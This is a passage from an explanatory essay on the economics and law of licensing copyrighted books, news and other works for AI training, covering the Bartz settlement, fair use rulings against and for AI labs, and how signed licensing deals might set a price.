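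Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, the largest known recovery in a US copyright case. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them.

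The price per book is easiest to understand beside the amounts that a court could have awarded for the same list:

| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,112, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

The authors accepted about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars, a total that would have required a much longer list of works than the one in the settlement. Either maximum total in the table exceeds the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors while it was settling the case.

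Few of the 7 million files led to a payment, because some were duplicates and many belonged to owners who did not qualify. Jenkins (2025), in *What is the value of a pirated book copied to train LLMs?*, explains that a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a registration with the US Copyright Office from before Anthropic downloaded it. Authors whose books were not on the settlement list received nothing from the settlement, however useful their books were to Claude. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees and Martínez-Olguín awarded a little over $101 million, which leaves about $2,900 for each book on the list. Authors usually share that with their publishers, and Jenkins quotes an estimate of $1,000 to $1,500 for a traditionally published author.

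In return, Anthropic is free of claims over its conduct up to 25 August 2025, and it agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not buy a licence for future training. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately.

Several authors objected that the sum was too small. Claims Journal reports that Martínez-Olguín overruled them because their complaints ignored "the overall risks and rewards of a trial", which judges usually consider when reviewing a class settlement. Neither she nor Alsup had to decide what a willing publisher would have charged Anthropic to use a book.

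Courts have long hesitated to treat settlements as market prices. In *Rude v. Westcott*, a patent case of 1889, the Supreme Court refused to value an invention by settlement payments, because people will pay to avoid the cost and risk of a lawsuit whatever the invention is worth. The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning in *LaserDynamics*, the disc-drive case. One defendant, BenQ, had settled for $6 million shortly before its trial, after the judge had sanctioned it for misconduct in the litigation. The payment was six times the next-highest licence fee for the patent, and the court held that the jury should not have heard about it. But courts sometimes do consider such prices. In *ResQNet v. Lansa* (2010), the Federal Circuit thought that a licence arising from litigation was the most reliable one in the record, and the judge in Jarvis's case considered Jarvis's offer to settle for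 $15,520 along with the other prices.

The Bartz figure would be poor evidence of a royalty even by the more lenient standard. It is payment for downloading and keeping pirated books, whereas a training licence would pay for a use that Alsup had found lawful without one. The $750 minimum pushed the figure up, because it applies even to a book that nobody would pay $5 to train on, while the chance that Anthropic would win on appeal pushed it down. Every book also earns the same amount, bestseller or forgotten manual, which no willing buyer choosing books one at a time would agree to.

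The $3,000 can still influence later prices. A publisher and an AI lab negotiating a training licence today both know what pirated books cost Anthropic. If they agree on a similar amount, a future court may well accept their contract as a comparable licence because they didn't sign it to end a lawsuit. Part of the price would still have come from the limits Congress set for statutory damages in 1999.

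## The view that no licence is owed or could be bought

A lab owes a licence fee only if it needed a licence. The labs say they did not, because US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Two federal judges in California have agreed with them about training. The labs also say nobody could have bought a licence covering everything in a training set. If either claim is right, a court has no reason to imagine a negotiation.

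Whether a lab owes anything and how much it would owe are separate questions, and much of the evidence in the lawsuits bears on only one of them.

### Fair use comes before the price

Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, they look especially at whether the use is transformative, meaning that it puts the work to a substantially new purpose. A lab that wins on fair use pays no licence fee or statutory damages, and a judge who finds the question close can't award a reduced fee instead.

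This all-or-nothing rule has a large effect on what people agree to pay. Suppose a court would award an author $1,000 for a book if it found that the lab had infringed, and both sides think the lab has a 60 per cent chance of winning on fair use. Leaving legal costs aside, the claim is worth $400 in a settlement, while a judgment would give the author $1,000 or nothing. The book is equally useful to the lab whichever amount the author receives.

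A lab that wins on fair use still has to pay for its copies of the books. In 2024 Anthropic began buying printed books in bulk, spending millions of dollars, then cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use. But he found that the pirated copies in Anthropic's library had displaced sales of the authors' books, one for one. On his reasoning, a lab owes what any other reader would pay for a copy, which may be a few dollars second-hand, and nothing more for training on it.

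### Why an unpaid fee may not count as harm

Copyright owners who sue the labs often say that the labs harmed them by not paying for training. The circularity objection is that this assumes the labs owed payment, which is the question in dispute. Suppose a newspaper quotes three sentences of a novel in a review without paying, and the novelist says she lost the fee she would have charged. The newspaper owed that fee only if it needed permission to quote, which is what the judge has to decide. No defendant in a fair use case has paid for the use, so if an unpaid fee counted as market harm, every defendant would have caused it.

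The Second Circuit faced this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their files. The Copyright Clearance Center had begun selling licences for that kind of copying. The majority counted the lost fees as harm, but only because the market for licences was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented and called the reasoning circular, since under the majority's rule a working market for licences is evidence that the user needed one.

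Later cases narrowed the rule. In *Bill Graham Archives* (2006), about concert posters reproduced in a history of the Grateful Dead, the same court held that owners can't claim lost fees as harm when the use is transformative. Judge Leval counted the unpaid fee as market harm in the Davis eyewear case, but he had already found that the Gap's advertisement was not transformative. The labs therefore put most of their effort into showing that training is transformative. If they succeed, the circularity objection bars owners from claiming lost training fees as harm.

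The circularity objection applies only to whether a fee is owed. If a judge finds infringement on some other ground, such as lost sales, using a licence fee to measure the damages is not circular.

### How Alsup and Chhabria differed

Alsup ruled in *Bartz* on 23 June 2025. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court, ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the books Meta used to train its Llama models. Both judges found that training was highly transformative and refused to count lost training fees as harm. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Chhabria held that counting the fees would make the fourth factor circular and make it favour the owner in every case.

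They disagreed about competition from the models' output. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* complained that Claude would help people produce a flood of books competing with theirs, but did not allege that it had given users copies of their own. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to competing books, and said that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

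Chhabria thought the comparison was bad because a school can't produce a practically unlimited number of novels in a fraction of the usual time. He thought a model that does so may harm the market for the books it was trained on, even if it never copies a sentence from them. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. He expected the harm to vary by type of work. AI-written romances and spy novels could take many sales from human authors, but well-known writers might lose few. He thought that copyright owners who proved dilution would often win, and that training without permission would be illegal in most cases.

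Meta won anyway. The authors had barely argued dilution and had no useful evidence of it. Meta's expert tried to make Llama reproduce their books and got no more than 50 words from any of them. Chhabria wrote that his ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, advises later plaintiffs to bring economic evidence of the market and the harm.

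Dilution avoids the circularity objection because the harm is lost sales, which an author can suffer whether or not the lab needed a licence. It therefore supports the claim that labs owe authors something, but it is much less help in setting the price of any one author's licence. Suppose AI-written romances would cost a novelist $2,000 in sales. If she alone refuses to license her books, the lab trains on everyone else's, the same romances appear, and she still loses nearly all of the $2,000. Licensing her books adds almost nothing to her loss, so m, the least she should accept, is close to zero. If all romance novelists could refuse together, m would include the whole loss.

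The US government rejects the theory. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting fair use in the lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. According to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, the department argues that judges should assess a model's outputs separately from its training, and that a new work in the same genre that does not copy the original causes no harm that copyright recognises. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has long defended this kind of copying, agrees. His *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) points out that Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to his decision, so it is not binding.

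### Whether anyone could have bought the licences

The labs also argue that they could not practically license their training data. A group of music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 for training Claude on song lyrics. Anthropic's expert witness, the economist Steven Peterson, told the court that a competitive market in licences for the data used to train a leading model would be impracticable. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the company could not reach agreements with enough owners to cover the billions of texts that such a model needs.

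Suppose a lab wants to use the work of five million people, and that finding each one, checking who holds the rights and signing a contract costs $200. The lab would spend $1 billion before it paid any of them. If the average person's work is worth $50 to the lab and its owner would accept $1, a deal would make the two sides $49 better off in total, but it would cost $200 to arrange. A contract with a publisher that has 20,000 books would cost only $1 a book, even if it took $20,000 to negotiate.

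This argument explains why a deal might not happen, but it doesn't show that the work has no value, since the lab in the example would pay up to $50 for the right to use it. In the hypothetical negotiation, the two parties have already found each other, so a court that found infringement could award something between $1 and $50. The cost of arranging deals is relevant to fair use because, under *Texaco*, an owner can claim harm to a licensing market only if that market exists or is likely to develop.

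Meta gave evidence that it had tried to buy licences for books from several large publishers. Some showed little interest, and publishers generally didn't hold the AI training rights, which their contracts left with individual authors. No organisation could license those rights for many authors at once. Meta dropped the effort and downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Its account is good evidence of who held the rights in 2023, when few contracts mentioned AI, but weaker evidence of whether a market could form, because Meta stopped trying after finding free copies.

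Chhabria called the idea that a loss in court would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their models, and that if they needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them.

Sag makes the practical argument more carefully. He accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does at ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music in the US, and that labs will pay for a few concentrated and valuable collections such as Reddit's. But he thinks licensing can't scale to billions of rights, and that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of what a leading model trains on. A study for the European Parliament (2025) also warned that relying on licensing markets alone could make rights expensive to clear and leave too little training data. But it proposed a statutory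 licence, so it supports the labs' claim that the market has a problem but not the claim that owners should get nothing.

Peterson's argument is weakest when applied to the plaintiffs. Three or four companies hold the rights to a large share of commercially valuable lyrics, and they already license lyrics to websites that display them. The RIAA (2026), the trade group for US record companies, told the court that a workable market for licensing music to train AI already exists. If so, Anthropic could have licensed the lyrics even if it could never have licensed the rest of the web.

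In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics while the case continued. She wrote that the publishers were asking her to define the boundaries of a training-licence market before anyone had settled whether training needs a licence. In 2026 both sides asked for a ruling on fair use without a trial. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers accuse Anthropic of copying lyrics to train Claude and of training it to reproduce them. Konnath's *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares Claude's training to the way people learn by reading.

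### The Copyright Office's reply

The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025. The White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. The report is advice that judges may ignore.

The office applied the *Texaco* rule to one market at a time. Where owners already sell training licences, or feasibly could, it thought lost fees should count against fair use. Where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the fourth factor may favour the lab. A lab might therefore owe money for stock photographs or recorded music and nothing for old forum posts. The office also endorsed the theory of market dilution, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

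This answers the argument that no market could cover everything, because a partial market can still be harmed. It does not fully answer the circularity objection. Alsup and Chhabria would say that if training is transformative, it doesn't matter how many licences people sell. The office's approach also gives both sides a reason to influence the evidence. Each licence a lab buys makes the market look more workable and strengthens the next owner's claim, so a cautious lab may avoid signing. Owners may accept a low price for an early deal because it helps show that a market exists.

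### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Only one US appeals court has ruled on copying to train an AI system. It ruled for the copyright owner, against an unusually direct competitor. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers search for court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision, and link each one to the relevant passage. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from the decisions.

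Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to its content and was refused. It then hired LegalEase Solutions to write training material. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Its writers based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

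Judge Stephanos Bibas found in February 2025 that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. He relied on harm to the market for legal research tools, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and to a potential market for data to train legal AI. He said an effect on that potential market was enough, and that Ross had not shown otherwise. Sag (2025) complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Bibas barely explained why Ross's copying differed from the copying that courts had allowed for Google Books and plagiarism software.

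Ross appealed to the Third Circuit. According to *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, an account of the hearing by the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had paid someone else for the material after being refused a licence, which showed that there was a market for it. Ross answered that nobody buys individual headnotes, and that no training market could exist when it was the only company to have used them for AI. That last point was not quite right, since Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tool on them.

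On 29 September 2026 the court unanimously upheld Bibas's ruling. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough to protect, and that Ross's use was not fair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw did. She stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI and produced no writing of its own.

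The ruling rests mainly on direct competition. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", and gave Thomson Reuters the fourth factor, market effect, because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That reasoning offers little help to an author whose only loss is an unpaid training fee. A thriller writer can't easily show that ChatGPT substitutes for the thriller as Ross did for Westlaw, though a publisher of encyclopaedias or recipes has a better chance.

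Ross also argued that it had needed the headnotes. The court replied that LegalEase could have written the questions from some ten million court decisions, which are free of copyright. The headnotes only made this easier, and "ease is not a justification for copying". The same fact would help Ross if a court had to price the licence. Ross could have paid people to write the questions from the decisions, so it should not have paid more for a licence than that extra work would have cost. Thomson Reuters, which stood to lose subscribers, would have wanted far more, and its refusal suggests that no price would have suited both. The appeal concerned only whether Ross had infringed, so the judges didn't have to set a price.

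A lab training a general model is usually in the opposite position. It can argue that the copying was necessary because no other text would do, which helps its fair use defence. But a user with no good alternative would also pay a high price for a licence. If a court rejects the defence, the owners can use the lab's own argument to seek higher damages.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The largest set of claims is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling together more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, other news publishers, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. Kang (2026),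 in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 that support the plaintiffs, 19 that support the defendants and 8 that support neither. Stein has not yet ruled.

He must follow Second Circuit precedent, including *Texaco* and the later cases that narrowed it, but not the rulings of Alsup or Chhabria. Evidence that labs buy training licences could therefore matter more in New York than it did in California. The outside groups seem to have expected this, since they wrote more about the licensing market than about any other issue. A brief from the Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, took no side but argued that training licences are workable.

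OpenAI says that its models learn from articles and rarely repeat them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This supports its claim that ChatGPT does not replace the articles by copying them, but it is little evidence about dilution, which doesn't depend on copied sentences.

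The Justice Department argues in its statement that a wrong ruling would leave only the largest companies able to afford training, because licence fees would act as a barrier to entry and amount to "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". This is an argument about how much labs would pay, but the department uses it to argue that they should pay nothing. A fee of $3,000 a work would keep out most new companies, but a fee set as a small share of revenue would cost a start-up with no revenue nothing. Stein is free to disregard the statement, which Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report surprised key government agencies.

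*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. If each work earned a separate award, even the ordinary minimum of $750 would come to $8.1 billion. The total would be lower, because some works may not qualify and a court can treat a whole issue of a newspaper as one work. But if Stein finds that training was fair use, the award for training would be zero.

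Stein could also give different answers for different uses. ChatGPT now often fetches news articles when a user asks a question and builds its answer from them, a process called retrieval. The news publishers argue that neither retrieval nor training is fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If he agreed, OpenAI would owe nothing for training on news articles but would still need a licence to fetch them and use them in its answers.

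## The view that signed deals reveal the price

If a court finds that a lab needed a licence, it has to decide what the licence was worth. Publishers say the market has already set a price, because labs have been buying training data since 2023. A court could start from the prices in those deals and adjust for how they differ from the licence at issue, as patent courts do with comparable licences.

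### The market that publishers point to

In March 2026 four trade bodies for publishers and authors backed the music publishers who are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) lists fifteen companies that license text for AI, along with the publishers each has signed. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Perplexity and Mistral, but not Anthropic, which the trade bodies call a holdout. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for the authors suing Meta, similarly told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that licensing for training was already happening "on a large scale".

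The list is good evidence that labs buy text, but it has no prices and mixes several kinds of purchase. More than 8,000 of the publishers on it license their articles to Dow Jones for Factiva, its news database. Another 1,000 or so work with ProRata, which runs an AI search service and shares revenue with publishers whose articles it uses. Neither arrangement is mainly about training a large model. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, thinks training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

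Better evidence about training came from Meta's files, which the plaintiffs obtained in *Kadrey v. Meta*. *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that Meta first set aside $200 million to license datasets, including $100 million for books, and then downloaded pirated books instead. *Plaintiffs’ Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) describes four small book deals that Meta signed in 2023. It also quotes a strategy document from June 2024, in which Meta's staff aimed to license 10 to 20 per cent of the text for their next model, Llama 4. The staff estimated that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licences and that a typical deal took about six weeks to close. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that a sophisticated company would not analyse a licensing market unless one existed.

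Meta (2025) replied that its staff saw licensing as a "surgical lever" for small amounts of text that it couldn't get any other way. According to the same strategy document, no reasonable budget could buy the tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an advanced model needs. The two accounts are compatible because Meta planned to pay for some text and take the rest for free. The prices it was willing to pay therefore apply to the text it chose to buy.

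### The economist in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Daniel Spulber, a Northwestern University economist hired by the authors, argues in *Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber* (2025) that comparable licences give an estimate of the market value of training data. A willing buyer and a willing seller agree to a signed licence, so its price reflects both the benefit to the buyer and the cost to the seller. In the bargaining formula, the price of a deal always lies between m and M. A court that knows the price therefore doesn't need separate estimates of m, M and the owner's bargaining power, which are the hardest things to prove.

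Spulber called the market for licences to train on books and similar works "well-established, large, and rapidly growing". Meta complained that publishers did not hold the training rights. Spulber replied that publishers can act as intermediaries by getting their authors' consent and negotiating one set of royalties for many books.

The authors' public filing of the report leaves out most of the section on royalties, including any price per book. The dollar figures in the public part measure the sales that publishers and authors might lose to AI-written text. Spulber had no direct measure of lost book sales, so he used figures from other businesses. Chegg, which sells homework help, was losing about 14 per cent of its subscribers a year. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, was falling by an average of 10 per cent a year before ChatGPT's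 release and by 41 per cent a year afterwards. Freelance writers on the job site Upwork were earning about 5 per cent less.

Spulber applied the smallest and largest of these falls to the US publishing industry's revenue in 2023, $29.9 billion, and to the $10,000 that the median full-time author earned from books in 2022:

| Assumed fall in revenue | Publishers' loss per year | Average author's loss per year |
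|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $1.5 billion | $500 |
| 30 per cent | $9 billion | $3,000 |

These figures are weak evidence about books. A chatbot can answer a programming question, so a programmer has no reason to visit Stack Overflow, but it can't supply a particular novelist's next book. Meta's lawyers pointed out that Spulber testified he knew of no book written with a Meta model. The figures also combine the effects of every lab's models, so an expert would have to work out Meta's share.

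A court also cannot use them as licence prices because, as with the romance novelist, an author who alone refused a licence would have lost almost as much.

At a hearing in May 2025, the authors' lawyer David Boies cited Spulber's report to show that the authors had argued AI would flood the book market, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *At hearing before Judge Chhabria, Meta appeared one step away from prevailing* (2025). Chhabria disagreed. Because he did not count lost training fees as harm, he had no reason to examine whether other deals could set a price for the authors' books.

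### What labs have paid

Most deals have no public price. The public learned of Condé Nast's 2026 deal with Meta because its chief executive, Roger Lynch, mentioned it at a company meeting. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, describes it as a multi-year agreement but gives no sum. White (2026), in *Pay Us for Our Content*, relays a report that the publisher Mediahuis secretly agreed a €40 million deal with Google, but nobody can compare that figure with other prices without knowing how long the contract runs or what Google may do with the articles.

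Some sellers publish their terms. The academic publishers Wiley and Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, told investors about AI deals in 2024. The Authors Guild published the terms that HarperCollins offered its authors, and Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. Most of the other figures below came from people who knew about the deals and spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters or Bloomberg. Universal Music and the AI music company Udio announced their agreement without giving a price.

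| Seller and buyer | Date | Sum | Term | What the buyer got | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | 3 years | News articles for Meta's AI; exact uses not public | *Wall Street Journal*, relayed by Davies |
| Universal Music and Udio | October 2025 | Not public | Not public | End of a lawsuit, and music for a new AI service | The companies |
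| *New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Training, plus summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa | *Wall Street Journal* |
| YouTube creators and several AI companies | January 2025 | $1–4 per minute of video | Not public | Unused footage for training | Bloomberg |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per title | 3 years | Training on selected older books | Authors Guild |
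| Wiley and an unnamed technology company | June 2024 | $23 million | One-off payment | Training on academic and professional books | Wiley |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million, in cash and credits | 5 years | Current and archived articles, for answers and for improving products | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Informa and Microsoft | May 2024 | More than $10 million at first, then yearly payments | To 2027 | Non-exclusive access to academic content | Informa |
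| Freepik and two technology companies | April 2024 | 2–4 cents per image | Not public | Most of an archive of 200 million images | Reuters |
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not public | Continuing access to posts, including for training | Reuters |

News Corp would receive about $100 million a year from its two deals if Meta paid the maximum, or about 1 per cent of its revenue. Its revenue in its latest quarter was $2.28 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

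### Turning the sums into prices per work

The HarperCollins deal is the easiest to convert to a price per word, because Microsoft pays $5,000 per title for three years. A book of 80,000 words, a common length, earns 6.25 cents a word over that period, or about 2 cents a word per year. HarperCollins and the author each receive $2,500.

Freepik's price is also per item. At 2 to 4 cents each, all 200 million of its images would cost $4 million to $8 million, and the buyers took most of them. Video at $1 to $4 a minute costs $60 to $240 an hour.

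Before it listed its shares in 2024, Reddit told investors that it held more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments. Dividing the $60 million a year by 17 billion items gives about a third of a cent per item per year. Reddit keeps this money, even though its users own the copyright in what they write, because they gave Reddit permission to license it when they signed up.

The other deals can't be converted into a price per work without guesswork, because nobody outside the companies knows how many articles OpenAI or Meta received from News Corp, or how many books Wiley sold. An expert with access to the contracts might find out. In *Kadrey*, only one outside agreement was in evidence, and Meta argued that press reports about the others did not show whether they were copyright licences.

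### Adjusting for the differences

Even Meta's expert accepted that identical deals are unusual in intellectual property licensing. IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* argues that recent training deals may serve as comparable licences where the data and uses are similar. Much of the argument is therefore about how to adjust for differences.

News deals usually combine several rights. OpenAI's deal with News Corp lets it use articles in ChatGPT's answers as well as to improve its products, and OpenAI pays partly in credits for its own technology, which presumably cost it less than their face value. The magazine publisher People Inc. described its agreement with Meta as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. To price past training, a court needs to know how much of a payment was for training, and few sellers have published that figure. The decisions on patent licences suggest that a plaintiff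 whose expert doesn't split the price of a bundle may recover nothing.

One way to isolate the price of training rights is to take the total price of a deal that includes them and subtract the price of a similar deal that doesn't. This may become easier as buyers pay for other uses separately. Yahoo recently joined a collective licence under which payments vary with how an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher, according to Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*.

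Some of the money in signed deals pays for access to data, not copyright. Meta's economist, Michael Sinkinson, gave the example of an agreement for access to court opinions, which are in the public domain. The buyer was paying for a collection that someone else had assembled and cleaned. Much of what Google pays Reddit is probably for access too, because Google gets a continuous, well-organised feed. A novelist whose book a lab found on a pirate site provided no such access, so an expert should subtract its value from the deal price before applying that price to her book.

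A deal that ends a lawsuit pays for the owner's promise not to pursue it. Universal Music was suing Udio when the two companies agreed to settle and to license music for a new service. Any total they publish will combine compensation for past copying with a fee for future use. The Bartz settlement doesn't reveal a licence price either, because it paid for past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for the future.

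Part of the price a famous publisher charges is for being able to name it as a source, a benefit that a lab training in secret doesn't get. On the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude credited the Associated Press for its polling data, and a credit like that makes an answer more believable. By contrast, Freepik's photographers are unknown to almost everyone who uses a model trained on their pictures, and their images sold for a few cents each.

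Fame may matter to training too. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* found a long discussion among Meta's scientists about teaching its models to write in the style of authors such as Kurt Vonnegut and William Faulkner. Meta answered that copyright does not protect style. That is a good answer to an infringement claim, but in a price negotiation a seller could still charge more for a book whose style the buyer particularly wanted.

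Freshness raises the price of news. The Anthropic deal with the Associated Press covered Election Night polling, which is worth much less a week later. Davies reports that Meta is launching its assistant, Muse, in more countries, where new users will ask about local news, sports and politics. The consultant David Buttle suggested that Condé Nast's articles on products and lifestyle would also help Meta's shopping features. A lab that trained a model in 2022 on newspaper archives did not receive new articles, so the owner can't charge it the rate for a live feed. Meta argued that news deals are a poor guide to the price of trade books, because a large newspaper company can license decades of its own text at once, while licensing the same amount of text from trade books might take thousands of separate negotiations.

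The prices in signed deals need little adjustment for exclusivity. Condé Nast has licensed its work to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, and the Associated Press has sold to most of the large labs, so these licences are evidently not exclusive. Unauthorised training is not exclusive either, because the owner can still sell the same work to other labs. A court would have to raise the price only if the copying had caused the owner to lose an exclusive deal.

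A larger problem is that a lump sum for many works and a fee for one can imply very different prices per work. An expert for a novelist would naturally choose the HarperCollins price of $5,000. At that rate, the $100 million that Meta set aside for books would have bought 20,000 titles, and the 7 million pirated books that Anthropic downloaded would have cost $35 billion. No lab would have paid that much for its library, so $5,000 cannot be the price of every book in it, though it may be a fair price for a carefully chosen one. The same problem arose in the photographer Chase Jarvis's case against K2, which had paid far less per image when it bought in bulk.

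The lump-sum deals have the reverse weakness. Dividing $23 million by the number of books Wiley licensed would give an average, but the buyer may have made the deal to get a standard chemistry textbook, with some of the other books merely included. In that case, the average would be too low for the textbook and too high for those other books.

Selection is the hardest difference to correct for, because the owners who signed contracts are not typical of those whose work the labs copied. Meta's strategy document described a "gap approach", in which staff compared publishers' catalogues with the books Meta already had from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, and planned to approach only the publishers with the most books missing. Suppose two publishers each have 10,000 equally useful books, and Anna's Archive holds 9,000 of the first publisher's and 1,000 of the second's. Meta would make an offer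 only to the second, because it already had nearly all of the first's books. In a hypothetical negotiation Meta could not use the pirated copies for free, so a court should price the two catalogues alike.

Other kinds of selection push the recorded prices up. Meta said that some publishers had too few titles to make a deal useful, so buyers' money went mainly to large collections. A lab would have offered less or nothing to an author with one book, because the deal would have been expensive to arrange. The price of a large, clean archive therefore overstates what small owners would have received, unless a publisher or collecting body can sell their work along with many others.

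Some owners refused deals because the price was too low. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith turned down HarperCollins's offer of $2,500 for his picture book *Santa's Husband*, saying he would probably do it for a billion dollars. The recorded price covers only the authors who found $2,500 acceptable. A court that applies it to Kibblesmith is setting a price he has already refused. The Ninth Circuit accepted in principle in *Oracle v. SAP* that courts may do this.

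### Whether the prices are too low or too high

Publishers who rely on signed deals also complain that the prices are too low. An owner normally gets a good price by withholding the goods until the buyer pays, but a publisher can't withhold text that a lab already has. Padilla and Prasad (2025), in *Demystifying licensing debates*, make the general point that unless a court enforces the owner's right to exclude users, they already have the use of what they are negotiating for, and their only incentive is to pay as little as possible.

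Meta fits this description, since it dropped its plan to buy books once it had decided to use pirated copies. According to one document, if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". That risk lowered what Meta would have been willing to pay. Anthropic resisted licensing for longer. Ehsan reports that as late as August 2026 digital media executives said Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans to sign licences. It first paid a digital news publisher in November, under a deal with the Associated Press.

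Labs make the opposite complaint, that the prices include things unrelated to the value of training data. When a publisher can afford to sue, a lab pays partly to avoid or end a lawsuit. The *New York Times* recently booked $4 million in costs for its AI litigation, and a defendant has to pay lawyers too. Publishers often license one lab while suing another, as the *Times* did when it signed with Amazon during its suit against OpenAI. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a Press Gazette tracker, reported that Canadian publishers had sued Anthropic in the same week that it signed with the Associated Press. Publicity is also worth money, because a lab that signs a famous newspaper can tell regulators, judges and customers that it pays for what it uses. Padilla and Prasad doubt that publishers can charge more than their content is worth, because a lab can turn to other text.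 That applies to future training, but a lab can't turn to another owner to end a lawsuit over copying it has already done.

Both complaints can be true of the same contract. Suppose a publisher with 50,000 books accepts $10 million from a lab, or $200 a book. In return, the lab gets a licence to train on all the books and a release from claims over past copying. The publisher registered 20,000 of the books in time to claim statutory damages. If it sued over those books and won, it would receive at least $750 for each, or $15 million in total.

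The court wants to know L, the price the two would have agreed for the licence alone if both were certain that the lab needed one. But they weren't certain. Call q the chance, in both sides' view, that the lab would lose on fair use. If the lab wins, it owes nothing for the past and needs no licence for the future. If it loses, it owes $15 million for the past and must buy the licence as well. Leaving legal costs aside, the lab should pay

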